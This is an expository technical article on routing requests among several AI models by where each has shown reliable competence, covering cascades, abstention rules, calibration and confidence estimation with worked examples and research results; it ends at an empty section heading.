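# Routing tasks among several AI models by where each is known to be trustworthy

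## What it means to route by demonstrated competence

Routing by demonstrated competence means running several AI models as one system and sending each request to a model that has already met a stated standard on requests of that kind. If no model has met that standard, the request goes to a person or gets no answer. Engineers used forms of the idea in pattern recognition and face detection long before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. Since 2023, it has become an active area of research on large language models, the systems behind those chatbots.

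The case for routing by demonstrated competence is that models have different strengths. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected the answers of 33 language models to questions from 21 datasets and found that no model did best on every dataset. Among the twenty small models, some came first on mathematics, others on code, and others on logic or reading emotion.

### The pool, the router and the region

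The *model pool* is the set of models, which can also include people, among which a system divides its inputs. The *router* assigns each input to a member of the pool, and it may be anything from a hand-written rule to a trained classifier. A model's *competence region* is the set of inputs on which someone has shown that the model meets a stated standard of accuracy or safety.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, distinguishes two reasons for distrusting a prediction. The first is ambiguity, where the model fails to capture the true relationship between inputs and answers in some part of the input space, perhaps because the data there are noisy or the model is too simple. The second is novelty, where an input differs too much from anything in the training data. A competence region excludes both kinds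 of input. An unfamiliar input falls outside it even if the model would have answered correctly, because the definition requires competence to have been shown beforehand.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, 600 routine and 400 hard. Model A is right on 98% of the routine requests and 53% of the hard ones. Model B is right on 90% of each.

| Correct answers | Routine (600) | Hard (400) | All (1,000) |
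|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 588 | 212 | 800 |
| Model B alone | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Perfect routing | 588 | 360 | 948 |

Perfect routing here means sending every routine request to A and every hard one to B. This gives 48 more correct answers than using B alone and 148 more than using A alone. Someone who could buy only one model would choose B, even though A is better at the routine requests, which make up more than half of the total.

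The example also shows why accuracy within a region is more informative to an operator than average accuracy. If the mix changed to 400 routine requests and 600 hard ones, A's overall accuracy would drop from 80% to 71% even though A had not changed. Its accuracy on routine requests would still be 98%, as long as those requests stayed the same. However, requests do not arrive with labels, so the router has to infer which kind each one is, and its mistakes reduce the gain of 48.

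### Three basic arrangements

The simplest arrangement has one model that may *abstain*, or give no answer. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, study such a system for identifying molecules from mass spectra, the patterns that a molecule's fragments leave in a measuring instrument. A wrong identification can misdirect a medical diagnosis. The model ranks candidate molecules from a database, and a scoring function measures confidence in the result. If the score falls below a threshold, the system withholds the identification, and an expert can review the case instead. In the running example, model A with a perfect rule for abstaining on hard requests would give 588 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and leave 400 requests unanswered.

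A *cascade* puts several models in a fixed order. Each one either answers or *defers*, which means passing the input to the next model or to a person. Chen, Zaharia and Zou built an early cascade of language models in *FrugalGPT* (2023). *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes its parts: a small trained model scores each question together with its answer, a threshold decides whether to accept that answer, and an optimiser chooses the order of the models and the threshold at each stage. In the example, if A went first and deferred exactly the hard requests, the cascade would also reach 948, but it would need 1,400 model runs because A would try every request.

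The second model in a cascade receives a biased sample of the requests. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes this effect in a face detector with 38 stages. Each stage either discarded a patch of the image as containing no face or passed it to the next stage. The remaining patches were harder than typical ones, so at any given detection rate the later stages raised more false alarms. Similarly, an accuracy figure measured on all inputs may not hold for a model late in a cascade. Model B is equally good on routine and hard requests, but real models seldom are.

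In the third arrangement, the router picks a model before any of them runs, so only the chosen model has to produce an answer. Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets*, trained one predictor per model to estimate from the input alone whether that model would be correct. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* describes a commercial version. The customer picks two models from one family, names one as the *fallback*, and sets a margin. The router predicts the quality of each model's response and uses the fallback unless the other model's predicted quality is better by that margin.

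Picking first takes less compute, since the example would need 1,000 model runs instead of 1,400, but the router has to judge without seeing an answer. A decision made afterwards can draw on more than the request, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its own words or the verdict of a separate checker, according to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026). *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that a one-step router can choose from a wide pool but cannot revise its choice after seeing the answer, while an ordinary cascade can reconsider an answer but cannot freely choose which model to try next. Deployed systems often combine the two approaches.

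### Routing for cost and routing for trust

Much of this research aims to save money. Chen and colleagues reported that their cascade could match the best individual model at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, by 4% in accuracy at the same cost. A router built to save money can therefore improve accuracy too, but designing for cost still differs from designing for trust. A designer who cares about cost looks for the cheapest way to keep average quality about the same, and will accept more wrong answers on some tasks if better answers on others make up for them. A designer who cares about trust first sets a standard, such as no more than 2% of answers wrong, and lets a model answer only where it has met that standard. The designer can then choose the cheapest model that qualifies.

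The difference matters because some routing mistakes are worse than others. Moslem and Kelleher point out that sending a hard request to a weak model risks a wrong answer, whereas sending an easy request to a strong model only wastes money and time. Most of the methods they survey combine error rate and cost into a single score, so the score cannot show which of the two mistakes a router made.

A prediction of quality is also weaker evidence of competence than a demonstration. AWS warns that its router is optimised only for English prompts, cannot adjust its decisions to performance data from the customer's own application, and may choose poorly in specialised uses. A hospital or a bank could find such a router useful but would still have to test the models on its own requests before claiming a competence region for any of them.

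The same router can serve either purpose. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a router that extracts up to thirteen kinds of signal from a request, including its topic, its language, the user's identity and the presence of personal data, and combines them through logical rules. One configuration, for a software developers' tool, tries cheap models before expensive ones. Another, for healthcare, sends sensitive requests only to models running on the organisation's own machines and removes personal data.

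A competence region can be based on whether a model answers correctly or on whether it is safe to send the model the request at all. The healthcare rule is mainly about safety, since a model that receives a request might help someone do harm or expose private information. A hospital could be forbidden to show patient records to an outside company's model even if that model reads them most accurately. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon is safe to ask, whatever its score on chemistry questions.

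A router that tracks only the first standard can do badly on the second. Moslem and Kelleher cite a benchmark on which routers trained on human preferences sorted requests by broad category and so sent jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) to weaker and less safe models. AI companies' fallbacks for risky requests are based on the safety standard.

### How to measure a divided system

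*Coverage* is the share of all inputs that a given model is allowed to answer. *Selective risk* is the error rate among only those inputs that it answers. If A answers the 600 routine requests and nothing else, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 12 out of 600, or 2%. A third quantity, the *accepted-error risk*, is the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer which some stage accepted. Here it is 12 out of 1,000, or 1.2%, and dividing it by the coverage gives back the selective risk:

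selective risk = accepted-error risk ÷ coverage = 1.2% ÷ 60% = 2%

Neither coverage nor selective risk means much without the other, since a model can keep its error rate very low by answering almost nothing.

Even the most accurate assignment of requests to models can be untrustworthy, because the best model available for a region may not be good enough. Perfect routing gives 52 wrong answers in 1,000, and 40 of them come from B on the 400 hard requests, where its error rate is 10%. Under a rule that allows 2% errors in each region, all 400 would go to a person, even though B is the better of the two models there.

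To choose how confident a model must be before its answer is accepted, people test thresholds on a *calibration set* of labelled examples kept out of training. Whether the result carries over to new inputs depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that swapping calibration examples with future inputs would not change their joint distribution. Loosely, this means that the order of the old and new requests carries no information. Under that assumption, the method that Jürgens and colleagues use lets a chemist set a tolerable error rate and obtain, with high probability, a set of accepted identifications that stays within it. A *distribution shift*, meaning a change between the inputs used for validation and those that arrive later, violates the assumption.

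A router's score should fall between two baselines. The *best single model* is the one with the highest average accuracy, which in the example is B, with 900 correct. A router that cannot beat it adds no accuracy. The *oracle router* always picks a model that is right, if there is one. It is stronger than the perfect routing described earlier, which is based only on whether a request is routine or hard. The oracle fails only when every model in the pool is wrong, and the share of such inputs is the *co-failure rate*. The accuracy figures for A and B do not determine this rate. Depending on how much their mistakes overlap, both could be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 52 requests, so the oracle would score between 948 and 1,000.

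In practice, routers have tended to achieve little of the possible gain over the best single model. Shnitzer and colleagues tested 18 open models on 29 datasets. The best single model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, averaged 68.8%. Choosing the best model for each dataset with hindsight would have given 77.3%. Their best practical router reached 69.4%, and two simpler versions did worse than Llama 2 70B. Those models are old now, but the pattern has lasted. Li and colleagues found that several recent routers, including a commercial one, failed to beat the best single model reliably. Models with different strengths make a gain possible, but a router still has to work out which model to use.

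### A short history

The oldest part of the subject is the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1957 for machine character recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and a general relation between error and rejection rates. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, Rice (1975) posed the question of how to choose among several algorithms for a given problem, and researchers later applied it with success to programs that solve logic puzzles. Cascades of classifiers followed in the 1990s. In *Cascading classifiers*, Alpaydin and Kaynak (1998) had a simple model learn the general "rule" and a second model handle the exceptions that the first rejected. In *MultiStage Cascading of Multiple Classifiers*, Kaynak and Alpaydin extended the scheme to a longer series, from simple and general models to complex and specialised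 ones. Viola and Jones's face detector made the cascade fast enough to process 15 images a second on an ordinary computer of 2001. Language-model routers date from 2023, with those of Chen and colleagues and Shnitzer and colleagues among the first, and by 2025 OpenAI had built real-time routing into GPT-5.

In the example of the 1,000 requests, they were already sorted into two kinds and each model's accuracy was known. Anyone building a real system has to work out both, which raises three questions. How can one find the region in which a model is reliable? If each model has a guarantee for its own region, when does the whole system have one? And which properties that hold for a single model does routing break?

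## Choosing between answering, passing on and abstaining

Suppose a designer knows, for every input x, the probability p(x) that a given model will answer correctly. Real systems have only estimates of p(x), and how well they decide depends heavily on how accurate those estimates are. Working out the best decision for known probabilities is still a useful first step, because some common designs decide badly even when p(x) is known exactly.

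### Answering or abstaining

With one model, the choice is between answering and abstaining. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing, and an abstention d. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p(x), so it is worthwhile whenever 1 − p(x) is no more than d. Rearranged, this is Chow's rule:

answer if p(x) ≥ 1 − d

If sending a case to an expert is a fifth as bad as making an error, d is 0.2 and the model should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Applying this rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above 80%, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point for the same value of d, noting that it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%.

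The penalty d is often hard to set. A hospital cannot easily say how many needless reviews are as bad as one misdiagnosis. It could instead fix the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts answers whose p(x) is above some threshold, rejects those below it, and accepts a random portion of those exactly at it. The result holds for any fixed model, including a poor one.

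However, a threshold that meets the target for average error can still let through requests with a much higher risk of error. Take model A from the earlier example and allow a selective risk of 5%. Answering all 600 routine requests gives 12 errors, or 2%. To get the highest coverage, the system then also answers hard requests, of which A gets 53% right, until it reaches the limit. It can answer 42 of them, picked at random, and end with about 32 errors in 642 answers, or 4.9%. A designer who objects to answering hard requests at that accuracy has to set a separate standard for each region or a minimum for p(x), as Chow's rule does.

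### Passing an input to another model

Now add a second model. Let p1(x) and p2(x) be the two models' chances of being right, and let c be the extra cost of running the second, measured in errors. If c is 0.1, avoiding one error is worth ten runs. Keeping the first model's answer has an expected cost of 1 − p1(x), and passing the input on costs 1 − p2(x) + c. The better choice is therefore:

pass on if p2(x) − p1(x) > c

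Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that this rule is optimal for a two-model cascade. They also showed that a wrong decision loses exactly the distance between p2(x) − p1(x) and c, so mistakes about borderline inputs do little harm. In the running example, the gap between B and A on hard requests is 0.90 − 0.53 = 0.37, so passing them on is worthwhile at any c below that. On routine requests the gap is −0.08, so passing them on would do harm even if c were zero.

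Chow's rule is the special case in which the second model is never wrong. Setting p2(x) to 1 gives "pass on if p1(x) < 1 − c", which is Chow's threshold with c in place of d. So a designer who assigns a single fixed penalty to expert review assumes that the expert is equally reliable on every case.

For a larger pool, the best choice is the model with the lowest value of

(1 − p_i(x)) + λ × cost_i

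where λ converts money or time into errors. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, proved this for pools whose members change after the router's training. A λ of zero means an unlimited budget, and the rule then picks the most accurate model for each input. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, derived an equivalent rule and dealt with ties. If two models offer the same trade-off on a type of request, the optimal router sends a fixed share to each, chosen so that the average cost exactly meets the budget.

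This formula picks the option with the best trade-off, which may still be a bad answer, so a designer with a fixed standard should apply it only to models that meet that standard on the given input.

Abstaining is a third option, with a penalty of d. Suppose p1 is 0.4, p2 is 0.5, c is 0.1 and d is 0.3. The expected loss is 0.6 for answering, 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for passing on, and 0.3 for abstaining, so the system should abstain without running the second model. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) adds this option to cascades by giving two confidence thresholds to every model except the last. The model's answer stands if its confidence is above the upper threshold, the input moves to the next model if confidence is between the two, and the whole cascade abstains if confidence is below the lower one.

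Early abstention depends on small and large models tending to fail on the same inputs, since otherwise a small model's low confidence would be a poor guide to the large model's chances. Compared with cascades in which only the last model could abstain, early abstention raised the abstention rate by 4.1% on average over six benchmarks, and lowered cost by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%. On a combined measure of all three, the improvement was 2.2%, and one benchmark got worse. The gains were largest where cost mattered a lot and the penalty for abstaining was small.

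### When the first model's confidence is not enough

Many cascades ignore p2. They pass an input on when the first model's confidence, usually the probability it assigns to its own answer, falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, c = 0.1, and the confidence exactly equals p1.

| p1 | p2 | Confidence-only cascade | Ideal rule | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | passes on | pass on | 0 |
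| 0.4 | 0.4 | passes on | keep | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | passes on | keep | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | keeps | pass on | 0.19 |

In the second row, the cascade uses another run and gains nothing. In the last row, it keeps an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong, though for 0.1 it could have had one with a 1% chance. Moving the threshold does not help, because no threshold on p1 can separate the first three inputs, which all have the same p1. Better calibration does not help either, because the confidence here is already perfectly calibrated.

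Jitkrittum and colleagues also found that confidence alone is enough if ranking inputs by p1 puts them in the same order as ranking them by p1 − p2. The simplest case is a second model that is equally reliable on all inputs, such as model B, which is right 90% of the time on both kinds of request. With c = 0.1, the cascade should pass any input with p1 below 0.8 to model B. The condition also holds if p2 rises with p1 but more slowly, so that the second model helps most where the first is weakest.

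They then tested three situations in which the condition fails. In the first, a small general image classifier passed pictures to a larger specialist model, trained on every dog picture but only a fraction of the others. When all the other pictures were included, a rule using only the first model's confidence did about as well as one that also used the second model's. With only 4% or 2% of them, the first rule kept sending non-dog pictures to a model that was bad at them, and the rule using both confidences did much better. In the second, random labels in the training data left both models guessing on some classes, so passing those images on had no benefit. In the third, the distribution shifted between training and testing. Some classes were rare in the training data, but all were equally common in the test set. The larger model handled the rare classes better, but the first model's confidence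 did not reflect this.

Running the second model to find out p2 would defeat the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead tried using a small extra network to predict, from the first model's output, how much the second model would improve on it. This network beat plain confidence in all three situations, but it could overfit. In one experiment on dog images, a version with only 64 and 16 units in its two hidden layers did well on its training data and failed on new images.

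For language models, a version of the same problem comes from question difficulty. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) divides questions into three bands. A small and a large model both get the easy questions right, only the large model gets the medium ones right, and both get the hardest ones wrong. Passing a question on to the large model therefore helps only in the medium band, but a cascade that passes on whatever looks hardest starts with the questions neither model can answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.522 for predicting from the number of reasoning steps whether the large model would fix the small one's mistake. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

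Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, turned this into an equation. Let a1 and a2 be the two models' accuracies, and let AUROC1 and AUROC2 measure how well the *first* model's confidence predicts whether each of them is right. Compared with passing on the same number of inputs at random, and averaged over all possible numbers, a two-model cascade gains

a1(1 − a1)(AUROC1 − ½) − a2(1 − a2)(AUROC2 − ½)

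The second term lowers the gain when the confidence score also predicts the second model's success. With accuracies of 60% and 80% and an AUROC1 of 0.8, the gain is 7.2 percentage points if the score doesn't predict the second model's success at all. If it predicts both models' success equally well, as a pure measure of difficulty might, the gain drops to 2.4 points.

Bouchard's experiments fit the equation. In tests on five benchmarks, with eight models to choose from and nine confidence scores, the best two-model cascades beat the best single model available at the same cost by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Longer cascades did no better than two-model cascades in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never gained more than 0.43 points. FrugalGPT, from 2023, used a three-model cascade and did not compare it with an optimised pair. When Bouchard simulated much better confidence scores, with an AUROC of 0.9, a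 third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. This benefit disappeared when the simulated scores also tracked difficulty that all the models shared.

These results are fairly strong evidence against judging a confidence score only by how well it finds the first model's mistakes. They are weaker evidence for training a score directly on the ideal rule, which Bouchard also tried. One such score, based on a numerical representation of the question and answer, gave the largest two-model gain on three benchmarks but the smallest on a fourth.

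### Deciding before or after a model has answered

After each model answers, a cascade accepts the answer or passes the task on by checking the confidence score against that model's own threshold. It also needs a rule for inputs on which no model's score is high enough. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns the existing answer with the highest confidence. No stage accepted that answer, so it does not count towards the accepted-error risk, even though the user receives it. Where errors are serious, abstaining or calling a person is a safer final step.

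The cost of a cascade includes every model it tries. If the cheap model costs 1 per input, the strong one costs 20, and the cascade passes on a share e of the inputs, the average cost is 1 + 20e. A router that picks a model first and sends the same share to the strong one costs (1 − e) + 20e = 1 + 19e, plus the small cost of running the router. With e = 0.3, the cascade averages 7 and the router 6.7, compared with 20 for always using the strong model, so the wasted cheap runs hardly matter. They matter more when the two models' prices are close. If the strong model cost only 2, the cascade would save nothing once it passed on half the inputs.

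Some confidence scores need several answers to the same question. With k answers from the cheap model, the cost becomes k + 20e. With ten answers, the cost is 16 at e = 0.3 and 20 at e = 0.5, where it no longer saves anything over using the strong model for everything. Pishehvar and colleagues show that, for this approach to save money, the strong model has to cost more than k/(1 − e) times as much as the cheap one. In one of their pairs, the large model was about twelve times the size of the small one, short of the 14.3 needed for ten answers at e = 0.3. For that pair, it would have been cheaper to use the large model for everything, however good the confidence score was.

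Delay is a bigger drawback. A cascade starts the strong model only after the cheap one finishes, so the hardest requests take longest. *SATER* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this extra wait in tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. The wait averaged 304 tokens with repeated sampling from a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. Training the model to write shorter answers and to refuse questions that it usually got wrong cut the wait to 6 tokens. A refusal takes only a few words, so the strong model can start almost at once. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes the decision while the first model is still writing, by repeatedly updating an estimate of whether that model will succeed.

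A cascade is slower because it waits for a model's answer before routing, but it has more evidence to use. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) measures the difference in a system that retrieves documents before answering. Features of the question alone predicted the right routing decision with a score of 0.563, compared with 0.678 for signals taken after the answer and 0.693 for both together. The question can indicate how complicated the task is, but not whether the retrieved passages contain what the model needs.

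Evidence from recent models is even less encouraging for routers that see only the request. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested four such routers on 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An oracle router would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7% on a mix of standard tests. The best of the four achieved about 9% of that gain, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Another, a language model that read a description of each candidate's strengths, sent every question to the best single model. Chen's explanation is that when leading models disagree, the wording of a question gives little indication of which is right. But these tests were easy and left little room for improvement, and routing before any model answers works better when requests fall into obvious types.

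### Agreement between models

Once a system has several answers to a task, it can use their agreement to decide whether to pass the task on. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) describes cascades in which a group of models answers at one stage and the input moves to the next if they disagree. Agreement is easy to check when answers are labels or numbers. For free text, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith measured how similar each of several small models' answers was to the others (*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, 2025). Their system returned the most typical answer if it was similar enough to the rest, and otherwise passed the task to a model with 70 billion parameters.

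On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, this method scored 84.3% with 40% of the large model's computation, compared with 82.7% for the large model alone. The small models ran in parallel, and the system could reach 98% of the large model's quality with 60% less delay. The method also works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden. On TriviaQA, where models must recall facts without a text to read, it scored 75.0% with the same share of computation, below 77.6% for a cascade based on one model's token probabilities and 80.7% for the large model.

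Agreement can also come from a single model that answers the same question repeatedly. Pishehvar and colleagues grouped about ten answers by meaning and used the spread across groups as the signal. On GSM8K, it detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871 and improved accuracy by up to nine points over passing on the same number of questions at random. It performed similarly well on a set of artificial sums, but they found that counting the digits and operations in the question worked just as well there and needed no model.

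Both forms of agreement have the same limits as confidence-only cascades, because they estimate p1, or its equivalent for the group, without measuring what the strong model would add. Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they make the same mistake.

### Combining the two approaches

Dekoninck and colleagues' *cascade routing* lets the system choose any model first, look at the answer, and then choose again. At each step, the system considers every set of models that includes those already run. It estimates the quality of the best answer each set would contain, subtracts λ times the set's total cost, and picks the set with the highest result. It then runs the cheapest model in that set that has not yet run, or stops if they all have.

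Their example has two models with costs of 0.5 and 1 and estimated qualities of 0.5 and 0.8. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring uncertainty in the estimates, the first model alone is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, the second alone 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70, and both together 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. The system therefore starts with the second model, whereas an ordinary cascade would have to start with the first. If the second model's answer is so bad that its estimated quality drops to 0.1, stopping is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 and adding the first model is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, so the system runs the first model too. With λ = 1, which gives cost more weight, the system would have started with the cheaper model, as a cascade does.

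The same analysis gives three conditions for an ordinary threshold cascade to be optimal: costs must not vary between inputs, the estimated quality of the models still to come must be the same for every input, and the latest model in a sequence must be as good as the whole sequence. The second condition closely resembles the constant p2 of Jitkrittum and colleagues.

Dekoninck and colleagues compared the methods by their average quality, in per cent, over a range of budgets. The baseline mixes single models regardless of the request.

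| Method | RouterBench, accurate estimates | RouterBench, noisy estimates | SWE-Bench | Multiple choice, Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind mix of models | 70.5 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 74.3 |
| Routing first | 83.3 | 72.7 | 40.5 | 74.9 |
| Threshold cascade | 84.5 | 69.8 | 38.5 | 74.8 |
| Cascade routing | 87.2 | 74.4 | 54.1 | 75.5 |

Cascade routing came first throughout, but the size of its lead depended on the estimates. On RouterBench, a collection of stored answers from eleven models, the estimates were the true scores with noise added. With a lot of noise, the threshold cascade did worse than the blind mix. On SWE-Bench, where models try to fix real software bugs, the system could check each attempt against the benchmark's own tests, an advantage few deployed systems have. Even there, most of the gain came from a better rule for when to stop, since an improved cascade with a fixed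 order scored 53.2. The multiple-choice column is the most realistic for everyday use, because the estimates came from the models' own token probabilities, and there cascade routing beat the blind mix by only about one point.

Later systems train the router by trial and error instead of computing these estimates. *RLCascadeRouter* learns cascade routing without a separate quality estimator. In Zhang, Feng and You's *Router-R1* (2025), the router is itself a language model that can break a question into parts, consult up to four models in turn, and write the final answer from their replies. Reliability is harder to establish for such routers because, without explicit estimates, a designer has no p(x) to compare with a standard. When the router also writes the answer, showing that each model in the pool is competent is not enough to show that the answer is reliable.

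## Estimating where a model is reliable

Chow's rule and its extensions need p(x), the chance that a model is right on input x. A designer can't observe p(x) directly, and has to infer how the model will do on new requests from which past requests it got right. First, some method scores each input or assigns it to a category. The designer then checks on fresh labelled examples whether the model meets the standard among high-scoring inputs or within the category. The groups of inputs that pass form the competence region.

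### Ranking and calibration

A score can be good in two separate ways. It discriminates well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. It is well calibrated if its values are accurate as probabilities, so that the model is right on about 80% of the inputs scored 0.8. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidence 0.99 and 0.97, and two wrong ones with 0.98 and 0.90. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. The calibration is poor, because the average confidence is 96% and the accuracy is 50%.

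The gap between a model's forecast of its own success and its actual success rate can be very large in recent models. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. An audit left 87 valid problems. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. A forecast of 50% for every problem would have had a smaller squared error.

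Even so, the AUROC was 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Such scores can help decide which problems to try first, but a forecast of 80% clearly does not mean that the model will succeed 80% of the time. The AUROC is also a rough estimate, because there were only nine successes and several of them shared a proof.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A designer with enough labelled examples can replace each confidence score with the accuracy observed at that score, but this will not help separate right answers from wrong ones if the scores are unrelated to correctness.

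### The model's own confidence

The easiest scores to obtain come from the model itself, usually from its token probabilities. If the provider hides these, a designer can ask the model how confident it is.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence as predictors of correctness in four models that answered without written reasoning. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and stated confidence had 0.51 to 0.68. Kumaran then had each model choose between showing its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average across the whole study. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain, the rest still predicted the choice, but its median AUROC for correctness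 was 0.49, no better than chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to measure mainly how likely a model is to commit to an answer.

Token probabilities lost their advantage for models that reason before answering. Stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons, probably because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its reasoning and the final token's probability captures little of it. But on one benchmark, Google's Gemma 4 reported a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, which made stated confidence useless for separating reliable answers from unreliable ones.

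A router that picks a model before any has answered needs a forecast of how likely each is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks. All were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except for Anthropic's Claude models.

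In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline tasks, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. On longer software tasks, only four of ten models ranked their chances of success significantly better at the end than at the first step, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. These models are now old, but in the 2026 result on conjectures, forecasts were also too high yet still useful for ranking.

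Pishehvar and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers worked well on school mathematics, but the method assumes that a question has one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on questions with one to six correct answers. The model's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, while its confidence, based on how widely its answers varied in meaning, fell from 60.8 to 45.2. A threshold on that confidence score would reject more of the questions with several correct answers, even though the model was more accurate on them.

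Developers can also train a model to abstain when it is unsure. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of this training came largely from better answers and much less from better decisions about when to abstain. A lower error rate after such training is therefore weak evidence that the model has gotten better at detecting its own mistakes.

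### Predictors trained on past results

A separate predictor can estimate a model's reliability without using the model's self-assessment. For example, Shnitzer and colleagues trained predictors on a record of which past requests each model got right.

The training labels determine what the predictor estimates. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) lists routers trained on correctness, on the scores of a reward model (a model that rates answers) and on human preferences. Only those trained on correctness directly estimate the chance of a correct answer. Text predictors also miss differences in difficulty that the wording does not show, and they go out of date when a provider updates the model.

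A nearest-neighbour method skips the training. It converts each past request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a new request, it finds the most similar past ones and uses the share that the model got right as its estimate. Rozza and colleagues note that simple routers like this can compete with more complex ones. But the estimates are noisy. If the model got 19 of the 20 nearest requests right, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate for similar requests could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

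Using more neighbours reduces the noise but brings in requests that are less alike. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, gives the best achievable rate for this compromise. If the chance of success changes smoothly with the input, and inputs vary along d dimensions, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(2 + d))

where n is the number of past requests. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(2 + d) times as much data, which is 16 times as much in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in ten.

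The same distance may also mean different things in different parts of the space. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between images and their correct labels, and found that it varied much more for some classes than for others. A single cut-off for "similar enough" would therefore be too strict in some parts of the space and too loose in others. Sarkar, Li and colleagues got steadier scores for deciding which image captions to reject by averaging over the nearest stored examples and comparing each caption with plausible wrong ones.

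A probe uses a model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network after it has processed a text. Bharucha and Pandhare (2026), in *ScoutRoute*, ran each request through one small "scout" model, compressed its hidden state and fitted a simple formula for each of five candidate models:

P_i = σ(w_i · e + b_i)

Here e is the compressed hidden state, w_i and b_i are weights learned from model i's past successes and failures, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Only the scout has to run before the router chooses a model.

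The AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 depending on the scout, and small general models made better scouts than specialists in mathematics or code. The average gap between predicted and actual success was 13 to 24 percentage points, compared with 32 to 47 for scores based on the scout's token probabilities. But Bharucha and Pandhare trained and tested the probes on questions from the same four benchmarks. Success rates differ between benchmarks, so a probe may do well partly by detecting which benchmark a question comes from, and it would lose that advantage on questions from other sources.

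The full router, which combined the probes with token probabilities and a guess at the benchmark, picked a model with the right answer for 67.8% of questions, compared with about 35% for a random choice and 82.7% for the oracle. The comparison left out the best single model, so it does not show whether routing was worthwhile.

A probe can also detect something other than correctness. Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's hidden state just after the model had answered. One predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined.

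### Categories and discovered subgroups

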